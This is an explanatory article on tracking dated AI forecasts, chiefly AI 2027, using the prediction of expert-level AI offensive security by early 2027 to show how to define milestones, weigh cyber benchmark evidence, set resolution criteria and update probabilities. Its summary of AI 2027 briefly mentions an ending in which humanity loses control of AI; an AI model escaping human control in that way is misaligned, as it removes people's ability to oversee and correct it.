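# Tracking AI capability milestones against dated predictions: setting upgrade thresholds and revising confidence

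## What a tracker records: events, status and confidence

Milestone tracking is the practice of checking dated predictions about artificial intelligence against what later happens. A tracker, who may be the forecaster or someone else, records the events that bear on each prediction, its current status, and how probable it still is. Trackers most often follow AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025. One reader has followed 53 of its predictions since then in the *AI 2027 Tracker*, and attributes its appeal to the vagueness of most earlier AI forecasts, which let forecasters claim they were right whatever happened.

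A prediction can have a date and still be vague. One example is "AI reaches expert-level offensive security by early 2027". Offensive security means breaking into computer systems, which professionals do with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The prediction is close to a passage of *AI 2027* set in February 2027, in which the leading AI is only slightly worse than the best human hackers. In October 2026, one careful reader could conclude that the prediction has already come true and another that it is still some way off, and both could cite respectable sources.

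### One sentence, two verdicts

The case that the scenario's hacking prediction has come true begins with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 security puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set, which runs from apprentice level to expert level. In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put average success on the apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and announced that a model had completed expert-level work for the first time. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long sequence of steps. Anthropic's own security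 team had meanwhile reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Based on that report, the *AI 2027 Tracker* rates the prediction as having come true about a year early.

A reader could dispute whether an expert-level milestone has been met because sources describe "expert" differently. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release about the December findings, described one expert-level task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience". The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same findings referred to tasks for experts with "over ten years". A task that requires only three years of experience would meet the government's description but not the institute's.

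*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets a standard far above a first success on an expert-level test. It measures AI against teams of top professionals. An AI can replace such a team when it completes 95% of the tasks that take the team a given time, and does so more cheaply or faster. Dean also warns that competition puzzles are significantly easier than the average real hacking task.

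Capability can also be measured by task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The UK AI Security Institute estimates how long each task would take a cyber expert, and calls horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models fail at some tasks that are quick for people and easily finish others that people find hard. Dean's "hacking horizon" instead measures the time taken by a five-person team of top professionals. An hour on that scale is five person-hours of elite work, so two people can quote "a one-hour horizon" and mean very different levels of skill.

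Results also depend on the harness, which is the software, tools and token budget around a model during a test (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). A model with a command line and ten attempts may solve a puzzle that the same model fails in a chat window. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research institute RAND, gives an example. RAND gave novices and more technical users eight hours and the best models of August 2025 in chatbot form, and both groups found the harder puzzles very difficult. People without security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with AI agents, which run commands and check the results themselves. The models have presumably improved as well, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harness. RAND adds that attack-only tests leave out whatever AI does for defenders. These tests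 therefore don't measure "offensive security" in the sense of success against a defended network.

A tracker also needs to record whose AI counts and who has to know that it reached the milestone. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noted that a public verdict on Anthropic's forecast could come late if the most powerful systems stay inside the company that built them. It was also unclear what probability Anthropic had meant, since only some of its phrasing suggested more than 50%. Even forecasters who judge their own predictions can struggle to reach a clear verdict. *Hurtling through 2026* discussed its author's prediction that AI would not so soon write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents went on to settle more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that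 the agents could write up the results without help. He called the prediction ambiguous and also "beaten in spirit".

Waiting won't settle the dispute either. People can declare such a claim true on any day before the deadline, but they can't declare it false until the deadline has passed, and "early 2027" has no exact end date.

### AI 2027 and its dates

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. According to its *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and had published a scenario in 2021 that held up well. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable in 2025, speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and take over all coding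 in early 2027. China steals the company's best model in February 2027. AI systems that do AI research then improve their successors until, around the end of that year, they far surpass people at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and humanity loses control of AI, and another in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

A tracker has to distinguish a forecaster's modal year, the single most likely year for an event, from the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event an even chance. The two differ when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and 42% to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 20%.

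*AI 2027* follows a most-likely path in this sense. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work) was 2028 when the scenario was published, and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the scenario's modal date with newer medians, and so overstated how much the forecasters' timelines had lengthened. Alexander had tried to prevent this misreading in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". A tracker who marks the later milestones "Behind" is therefore recording an outcome that the forecasters themselves thought more likely than not. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's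 pace.

The details warrant even less confidence. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that vaguer claims are more likely to be true but less useful, so the team included specifics that it considered individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire. The team also considered its forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. Until then it was mostly extrapolating straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, but after that AI's own contribution to research starts to change those trends. The passage about hackers is set just after that point.

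### Observation, status and confidence

Much of the disagreement over the hacking sentence comes from combining entries that should be recorded separately. An observation is a dated fact with a source, such as the score a model got on a test, along with the harness used and the organization that ran it. A status is a label that the tracker assigns under written rules. The *AI 2027 Tracker* uses Confirmed, Ahead, On Track, Behind, Emerging and Not Yet Testable. These labels mix outcome (Confirmed) with pace (Ahead, Behind) and with whether there is anything to test yet. Confidence is the probability that the stated outcome occurs by the stated date. A reader can't tell from "On Track" alone whether that probability is 55% or 90%.

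The columns can change independently, as the AI Futures Project's forecasts show. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI slipped from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo therefore gave the claim "AGI by the end of 2028" at least an even chance in April and less than that in January. During those nine months AGI did not arrive and no deadline passed, so a label such as Emerging would have been equally correct at both dates. Part of Lifland's shift came from mistakes the team had found in its own forecasting model rather than from events in the world. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, again without any milestone having resolved.

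Changes in confidence are easier to state using odds and likelihood ratios. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. The likelihood ratio of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A test score with a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a tracker has defined the hacking claim precisely, labels it On Track and gives it 60%. A score with a ratio of 2 raises the odds from 1.5 to 3, or a probability of 75%. The label stays On Track because the tracker uses Confirmed only when the milestone itself has been reached.

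A status can also change when confidence barely moves. By the time an official result changes a label from On Track to Confirmed, the tracker's confidence may have been at 97% for weeks, so the most visible change on the page adds almost no new information.

### Probability and the quality of the evidence

A tracker who records only a probability leaves out how much new evidence could change it. A probability of 70% can rest on a dozen consistent tests by independent laboratories or on one company's announcement about its own product. The next result will probably move the estimate little in the first case but could move it a great deal in the second.

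*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. They express likelihood using one of seven verbal grades, each with a numerical range and two alternative wordings.

| Probability | Wording | Alternative wording |
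|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI bases confidence on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Its directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. In AI forecasting, "confidence" usually means the probability, so a tracker who keeps that usage needs a separate entry, under another name, for what ODNI calls confidence.

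For the hacking claim, the separate entry would describe the sources. The zero-day count comes from the model's developer, which has privileged access and an interest in the result. The UK AI Security Institute has no product to sell, but its finding about expert-level work in 2025 concerned the first model that could do any such work. ODNI asks analysts to describe these features of a source, including its access, motivation and possible bias.

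The directive also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. The fact that Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days is information, while the claim that finding them amounts to expert-level offensive security is a judgment. That judgment depends on the assumption that skill at finding flaws carries over to breaking into a defended network. The two readers of October 2026 could agree on all the information and still disagree about the assumption, but this would be a much smaller dispute than their original one.

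### The order of work

A tracker first defines the claim by replacing words such as "expert" and "early" with milestones and a closing date that both readers would accept beforehand. The tracker then sets thresholds by stating what evidence would raise or lower the status; ODNI similarly wants its analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgments. Both steps should come before the results, since someone who already knows the score will be tempted to set the threshold just below it. When a result arrives, the tracker checks the harness, the source and how well the test fits the claim before deciding whether to admit the result as evidence. The tracker updates the probability and the expected date only after admitting the result. Finally, the tracker records the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change, much as ODNI requires of analysts who revise a published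 judgment.

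## Turning a phrase into milestones that can be judged

"AI reaches expert-level offensive security by early 2027" leaves at least ten choices open, and any of them can change the verdict from yes to no. A tracker has to decide which tasks count, which experts set the standard, and whether the AI must match one person or a team. The tracker must also decide how often the AI has to succeed, how many attempts it gets, what it may cost, and how much people may help it. Other choices are whether anyone defends the target, whether an unreleased model counts, and which day ends "early 2027".

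### The choices inside the phrase

Offensive security includes finding flaws in code, breaking into a network and moving through it unnoticed. AI can be much better at one of these than at another, so a tracker who counts only flaw-finding may decide the milestone has been met long before one who counts work inside a network. The target also matters, because a clumsy attempt that has no consequences in a simulation without defenders may alert the security staff on a real network.

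Allowing more attempts raises scores quickly. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Dean's forecasts of Cybench scores allow ten submissions per puzzle, and the model learns after each one whether it was right. He also requires cost parity, meaning that the model's computing costs no more than a person's wages for the same task. Whether a model meets that condition depends partly on its harness. The UK AI Security Institute found that its best harness reached a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimized one needed.

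Limits on human help are hard to define in the abstract, but a prediction can set them by naming an example. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), had predicted that AI would play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. She allowed only a general-purpose harness that gave no more help than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon, a public project, so anyone can compare a new harness with that one.

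Dean forecasts the abilities of the best model inside a company, which he expects to be ahead of anything on sale. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI has the same "early 2027" date, and Redwood Research chose to call that forecast false at the start of July 2027 if AI is obviously incapable by then of automating AI research, most companies' remote scientific work and most remote office jobs. Under this rule, the forecast would be neither clearly false nor clearly true if AI could automate its own research but not most office work.

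### Three existing definitions of expert skill

Dean defines an AI's hacking horizon as T if the AI can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five time T. He adds in a footnote that the AI must do so "for equal or less time/cost". The slash leaves it unclear whether an AI qualifies if it is faster than the team but more expensive.

Dean derives the horizon from Cybench instead of timing teams on real jobs. The fastest human team's time ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours, depending on the puzzle. Because competition puzzles have unusually clear goals, he treats solving all of them as equivalent to 50% success on hacking tasks in general. Organizers also pick puzzles that people can solve, whereas a team on a real job might have to try about five equally slow approaches before one worked. He therefore divides the human time by five, so an AI that solves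 even the 25-hour puzzles gets a hacking horizon of five hours. The choice of five is a judgment, and a tracker who divided by two would get 12.5 hours from the same score. Once models solve every puzzle, Dean extends the scale using his forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. Those longer horizons are extrapolations, and a tracker would need a new test to measure them.

His other measure, top-hacker-equivalents, is the size of the professional team that an AI could replace, at 95% success, on tasks of a given length. Dean calculates it from the hacking horizon. A horizon of 400 hours for five people is 2,000 person-hours, which equals 250 people working for 8 hours or 10 people working for 200 hours. (He calls 200 hours a work week in one place and a month in another. A month fits better, since 200 hours is 25 eight-hour days.) Larger teams coordinate less efficiently but can specialize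 more, and he assumes these effects cancel out.

A larger problem is that the calculation starts from a horizon at 50% success and ends with a measure that requires 95%, without any adjustment. The adjustment could be large. In late 2025, Redwood Research took a trend for software tasks published by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and extended it to the end of 2026. The result was a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success but only 3 hours at 80%. If hacking is similar, an AI with a 400-hour horizon at 50% success would replace far fewer than 250 people at the standard Dean sets.

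The UK AI Security Institute grades tasks by the person who could do them. Its four levels are the technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little knowledge of security; the apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience; the practitioner, with three to ten years; and the expert, with at least ten years and deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence. The institute isn't consistent about the lower levels, since its summary describes apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience. Years of experience are easy to understand but leave out cost, speed and teamwork. The levels don't include a pass mark, so a model can complete its first expert-level task while failing nearly all the others. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check the grading.

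A hypothetical system completes 60% of the tasks that take a top team of five a full day, at three times the team's cost. It has almost certainly completed some expert-level tasks by the institute's standard. Its hacking horizon is at least a day if speed is enough, but not if the cost condition also applies. It can't replace the team, because it fails 40% of the tasks. All three verdicts are correct, but none measures how the system would do against a defended network.

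### A ladder of milestones

A tracker can avoid choosing a single definition by splitting the claim into milestones of increasing difficulty. The ladder below has six.

| Milestone | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: a model completes at least half of a set of expert-level tasks, each set up separately | Skill at individual steps | Whether the model can link the steps |
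| Undefended simulation: it completes a whole cyber range in at least half of its attempts | Planning over a long sequence | Whether defenders would stop it |
| Defended simulation: it does the same while people or software try to detect and stop it | Success against opposition | Whether the range resembles a real network |
| Real software: maintainers confirm serious, previously unknown flaws that it found without human guidance, at a lower cost than a professional team's | Skill on systems that nobody built as a test | Whether an attacker could use the flaws to get in |
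| Live network: in tests that the owners have authorized, it matches a top professional team at equal or lower cost | Direct comparison with experts on their own work | Whether the result holds for other networks |
| Effects in the world: national cyber agencies attribute a stated share of serious break-ins to AI working without expert help | Use outside tests | Whether skill or low cost explains the break-ins |

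AI need not reach these milestones in order. Criminals might cause many serious break-ins with a mediocre but cheap system, because plenty of organizations have weak defences. A system could also match the best teams on live networks and have no visible effect for a year, because its developer keeps it private or because defenders get it first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), warns that the demonstration of a capability, its deployment and the resulting change in society may come at different times. It adds that whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders depends on real-world barriers as well as technical potential.

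For the same reason, no single milestone on the ladder can establish the whole claim. The isolated tasks and simulations cover only part of an expert's work, and the effects in the world depend on law, prices and defenders as well as on the AI's skill. The live-network test comes closest, but a good result at three companies may not carry over to a power station. Requiring all six milestones would delay the claim until the last one was met, which might be late for reasons unrelated to skill. Averaging them would also mislead. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. Similarly, a model that can do everything in offensive security except stay unnoticed may be very close to matching an expert or very far from it.

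A tracker should therefore give each milestone its own probability and date, and keep a separate probability for the claim as a whole. Cotra chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. A clear goal and an automatic check make a task easier to track, but they also make it easier to train and test a model on. So AI may manage these early, isolated tasks well before the messier work that experts do, and a tracker who extrapolates from them will expect the rest too soon.

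Each milestone should also add a new obstacle. For 2026, Cotra gave about an 80% probability that AI could make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt, and about 20% that it could make a ten-minute film good enough for a film festival. By August, Cotra thought these milestones were too close together, because most of the difficulty may lie in making one coherent scene. It would be a similar mistake to add a second cyber range to the hacking ladder that is merely longer than the first.

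### Choosing indicators that separate the possibilities

Milestones may be months apart, so a tracker also watches indicators, which are evidence about whether a milestone is near. A good indicator is diagnostic, meaning that its probability differs greatly depending on whether the claim is true. An indicator that everyone expects either way has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it should barely change the tracker's confidence, even if the news is impressive.

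The table below uses invented probabilities for the live-network milestone by the end of March 2027. It compares the hypothesis that AI will reach the milestone with the hypothesis that AI will do well in tests but fail against defenders.

| Event in the next six months | If AI reaches the milestone | If AI fails against defenders | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer announces a record score on a hacking benchmark | 98% | 96% | 1.02 |
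| AI companies spend more on computing power | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| An established security firm sells live-network tests with no human tester | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| An independent tester reports success in a defended simulation | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |

The record score would probably get the most press coverage, but it can barely change the tracker's estimate. The defended simulation is useful even if six months pass without a success, because the ratio is then 30% to 80%, or about 0.4, which counts against the claim.

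Intelligence analysts use a similar table for what they call indicator validation. They list the rival scenarios, rate how likely each indicator would be under each one, and discard the indicators whose ratings are similar across all of them. This catches the common mistake of listing events that fit the expected scenario without checking whether they also fit its rivals. A tracker of the hacking claim should include at least one more scenario, in which progress stalls. The record score is of some use in detecting a stall, since a long run without new records would be surprising unless progress had slowed.

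A high likelihood ratio isn't enough if the event is very unlikely to happen. The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this by building conditional trees. Forecasters name an earlier event, estimate its probability, and then forecast the final outcome both if that event happens and if it doesn't. They prefer events that would change the forecast a lot and have a reasonable chance of going either way.

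Suppose a tracker gives the live-network milestone a 40% chance. Using the figures in the table, success in a defended simulation has a 40% chance overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). Success would raise the tracker's probability to 70%, and failure would lower it to 20%. A government announcement that an AI working alone broke into one of its best-defended ministries would be stronger evidence. If the announcement has a 2% chance when the claim is true and a 0.1% chance when it is false, the ratio is 20, and the announcement would raise the probability to 93%. But it has less than a 1% chance of happening, and without it the probability would fall only to 39.5%. The tracker therefore learns much more on average by watching the simulation.

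A Redwood Research writer made the same point about Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, which he thought about 6% likely. He wanted predictions for earlier dates that Anthropic expected to come true and sceptics did not. One existing prediction was that AI would soon write 90% of code, but he considered this a poor measure because AI could write most lines while making engineers only modestly faster. Some Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them 20 to 40% faster.

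He therefore worked out what Anthropic's view would imply for earlier dates by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would usually complete two-week engineering tasks inside the company by June 2026 and fully automate research engineering by December. METR's trend pointed only to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and those were benchmark tasks, which are easier to check. A result in mid-2026 could therefore favour one view over the other, long before the deadline. The comparison is uncertain because it relies on his guess that horizons on a company's internal tasks are half as long as METR's.

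The review by Sarma and colleagues, which language models drafted and researchers directed and checked, ties its indicators to disputed questions. Performance on unfamiliar reasoning problems bears on whether current methods are enough for general intelligence. The share of AI research done by AI bears on whether progress will accelerate, and productivity statistics bear on how quickly new capabilities spread through the economy. Training costs, and whether models keep improving as those costs rise, bear on whether scaling is reaching its limits. For capabilities such as hacking, the review recommends following government assessments, which would show whether AI is moving from having knowledge to carrying out operations.

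Only the last of these indicators bears directly on the hacking claim. The review also rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, meaning consistent and independent, but a robust signal can still be useless for judging a particular claim. Spending on computing power, for example, will probably rise whether or not AI can beat a defended network.

### Resolution criteria for one milestone

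A tracker who picks the defended simulation still has to write down how to judge it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) used a simple template to turn news articles into forecasting questions. Each question came with background, a source of truth, a resolution date and a required answer format. A language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions, each from an article that was meant to contain the answer. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't settle the question unambiguously. Human question-writers may do better, but they have the harder task of writing criteria before anyone knows the answer.

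The following draft adds rules for disputes to that template.

1. Milestone: a single AI system completes every stage of a cyber range, while people or software try to detect and stop it, in at least five of ten consecutive attempts.
2. Conditions: nobody guides the system after an attempt begins. Each attempt costs no more than a professional team of five would charge for the same exercise. The testers may use any harness that they describe in their report.
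3. Source: a published report from the UK AI Security Institute or another government body that ran the test itself.
4. Fallback source: if no government body publishes a qualifying test in time, a report from an evaluator with no financial interest in the result. A developer's own announcement isn't enough.
5. Dates: the attempts end by 31 March 2027, and the report appears by 30 June 2027.
6. Edge cases: unreleased models count, as do models with their safeguards switched off. An attempt doesn't count if the system reached its goal through a fault in the test software. If the source corrects its report before 30 June, the correction replaces the original.
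7. Decision: three people, whom the tracker names in advance and who neither work for nor invest in an AI developer, decide by majority and publish their reasons.
8. Outcomes: "met" if a system passes; "not met" if testers ran a qualifying test and no system passed; "undecidable" if no qualifying test appeared.

The criteria have two dates because testers often publish months after a test. Chandak and colleagues had the opposite problem, which was that articles reported old events. When the model proposed a date later than the article's publication date, they moved the question's date back to the publication date. "Undecidable" is a separate outcome because a missing test isn't evidence about the AI. If the tracker scored it as "not met", the forecast would partly be about the publishing habits of government agencies. The pass mark is a compromise between certainty and the number of attempts.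 A system with a true success rate of 40% would still get at least five successes in ten about 37% of the time, so a tracker who worries about false positives should ask for more attempts.

### Two predictions that test the draft

The forecasting site Metaculus has had a question about general AI open since January 2020. In its early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, artificial general intelligence meant a single system that met four conditions:

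- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
- It scores at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
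- It explores all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be unified enough to explain its own answers, so that developers couldn't simply connect four specialized programs.

The conditions are much more precise than "general intelligence", but they no longer match it closely. A single large language model trained on pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and an old video game might satisfy much of the definition and still be incapable of most jobs. Metaculus now calls the subject of the question "weakly general AI" and has dropped the limit on SAT exams in the training data. The Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. If so, the date of "weakly general AI" may depend mostly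 on when somebody organizes a strict Turing test and a system passes it. AI companies have little commercial reason to organize one, or to have their best model play Montezuma's Revenge.

At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 19 April 2027, with the middle half of forecasts running from January 2026 to June 2030. Two months later, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median of 17 October 2027, and a later copy of the page gives 3 September 2027. The first change, of six months, could mean that forecasters expected AGI later, but they could also have thought a formal test less likely or reread the conditions. Metaculus has a separate question about the first general AI system, without the word "weakly", and its median in October 2025 was June 2033, more than five years later.

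Several of the draft's rules compare well with those of the Metaculus question. Metaculus accepted a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers as proof, whereas the draft excludes developers' statements. Metaculus also left disputes to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts of his choice, while the tracker names the judges before there is a dispute. However, the SAT condition shows that the draft has a gap. If a cyber range has been public for a year, a model may have trained on descriptions of it, and success would then be weaker evidence of skill. A limit on training data is hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. The draft should instead require a range whose solution nobody had published before the test, because the testers can confirm that themselves.

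Cotra's ambiguous prediction about a mathematics paper, which had a probability of about 20%, was flawed in another way. It combined two abilities, doing the mathematics and explaining it, and AI turned out to be much better at the first. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, but the prediction specified a paper. Planned Obsolescence concedes that AI might not meet the milestone by the end of the year because its writing is still poor.

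The companion prediction was easier to judge. It gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with a fixed date, fixed problems and an established way of marking them. Several systems got perfect scores in July. A prediction about video games could also be judged because Cotra had written down the conditions. AI agents won 6 of 10 runs of Slay the Spire at one difficulty level and none of 21 at a harder one. They used a harness built for that game, whereas the prediction required a generic harness and a strong player's win rate, so Cotra counted the prediction as unmet.

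Professional hackers, like mathematicians, have to write up their work, because a client who pays for a security test expects a report on what the testers found and how to fix it. The draft doesn't mention a report, so judges could disagree about a system that gets through the defended range but can't explain how. The tracker should add that only the attempt is judged, and make the report a separate milestone if it matters. Another of Cotra's predictions, that AI could organize a child's birthday party, may come true without anyone documenting it. One of the two AI models that helped with the scoring rated an unpublished success as likely, and the other rated it as unlikely. Under the draft's rules an unpublished success doesn't count, which will sometimes delay the verdict but lets all the judges read the same evidence.

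## Setting thresholds for upgrades and downgrades

Resolution criteria give only a final verdict on a milestone, and the draft criteria for the defended simulation may not produce one until 30 June 2027. Until then, anyone tracking the milestone needs status labels with clear meanings and rules for when new evidence should change the label.

### Labels that mean one thing

The six labels in the *AI 2027 Tracker* combine outcome, pace and testability. The "Emerging" label is for predictions with some early signs, and the tracker's owner requires explicit evidence to move a prediction beyond it. The owner uses AI agents to collect evidence every week and personally approves each status change.

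Each prediction gets only one label, so "Confirmed" doesn't show that the zero-day prediction came true about a year early. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing bugs in real software, but the best model at the time scored 74.5%. The tracker's owner calls this the clearest example of a prediction running behind. Read literally, though, the prediction is false because its date has passed.

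The totals have the same problem. About a year after the scenario came out, the tracker listed 14 predictions as Confirmed, 3 Ahead, 10 On Track, 4 Behind, 13 Emerging and 9 Not Yet Testable. Adding the first three groups gives 27 of 53, or 51%, which could be mistaken for a success rate, but only the 14 Confirmed predictions, or 26%, had come true.

Other trackers use fewer labels. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the path to AGI as On track, Wrong, Open or Pending. It has no separate label for a prediction that has already come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss after the year ends. This avoids mixing outcome with pace, but the overall score still depends on how partials are counted. With 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, the score is 48% if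 partials count for nothing and 57% if they count for half.

The version below gives each matter its own field.

| Field | Label | Entry rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Open | The closing date is still ahead, and no result satisfies the resolution criteria |
| Outcome | Met | A result from an accepted source satisfies the criteria |
| Outcome | Not met | The closing date has passed, and no system passed a qualifying test |
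| Outcome | Undecidable | The closing date has passed without a qualifying test |
| Timing | Early | Progress is over 10% faster than forecast, or the milestone came before its predicted date |
| Timing | On pace | Progress is within 10% of the forecast speed, or the milestone came on time |
| Timing | Late | Progress is over 10% slower than forecast, or the predicted date has passed without success |
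| Testability | Testable | A qualifying test exists, and somebody can run it now |
| Testability | Partly testable | Tests exist only for an easier, related task |
| Testability | Not testable | No relevant test exists |
| Working assumption | Treat as met | The probability is above a threshold that depends on the costs of error |
| Working assumption | Treat as not met | The probability is below that threshold |

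The 10% margins are arbitrary, but anyone tracking predictions should pick some margin before seeing the results. On this scale, the zero-day prediction is Met and Early, and the SWE-bench prediction is Not met and Late. Many predictions under Emerging would probably become Open and Partly testable. Confidence and evidence quality still have their own entries.

### What a wrong label costs

The working assumption is for people who have to act before anyone knows the outcome. A hospital planning its security budget, for example, has to assume either that AI can successfully attack a defended network or that it can't. A false upgrade means treating the milestone as met when it isn't, and a missed upgrade means the reverse.

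Let p be the probability that AI has reached the milestone. Upgrading is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Not upgrading is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_missed. Upgrading is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a missed upgrade does four times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a false upgrade does four times as much harm as a missed one, the threshold is 80%. The hospital might well choose 20%, since unnecessary security work does less harm than a break-in that closes wards. A newspaper that would have to retract a headline might choose 80%. At a probability of 40%, the hospital should act and the newspaper should wait, even though they agree about the evidence. A tracker who publishes a working assumption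 should therefore state the ratio of harms behind it, so that readers whose ratio differs can apply their own.

The ratio is usually a guess. If a missed upgrade is two to ten times as harmful as a false one, the threshold is between 33% and 9%. The rule also doesn't account for the option of waiting, which is attractive when a good test is due next week. It applies only to the working assumption. A 20% probability doesn't justify entering Met in the outcome field, however harmful a missed upgrade would be.

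### What ten attempts can show

Suppose a model completes a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version completes it in 6 of 10 (the UK AI Security Institute has reported both scores). The 95% exact interval for 3 in 10 is about 7% to 65%. There would be only about a 2.5% chance of three or more successes if the true success rate were 7%, and about the same chance of three or fewer if it were 65%. The interval for 6 in 10 is about 26% to 88%.

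Both intervals include 50%, so neither result establishes whether the model succeeds at least half the time. A model would need nine successes in ten attempts, or 61 in a hundred, to put the whole interval above 50%. The scores also don't establish that the newer version is better. Assigning the nine successes at random among the twenty attempts would give the newer version six or more about 18% of the time.

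A pass mark of five in ten, as in the draft criteria, can still settle a forecast because both sides accepted it beforehand. But a tracker who records a milestone as Met after exactly five successes should add that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

One success in ten attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the success rate. If the success was genuine, it proves that the model can do the task, but it is weak evidence of how often. How much the rate matters depends on the use. An attacker needs only a small success rate if they can try a thousand times unnoticed, but a high one if defenders will react after the first attempt.

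OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses two standards. It counts a security puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, which measures the best the model can do. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, it averages the results of single attempts to measure consistency. A model with a 25% chance of success on every attempt would score about 97% under the first method and 25% under the second.

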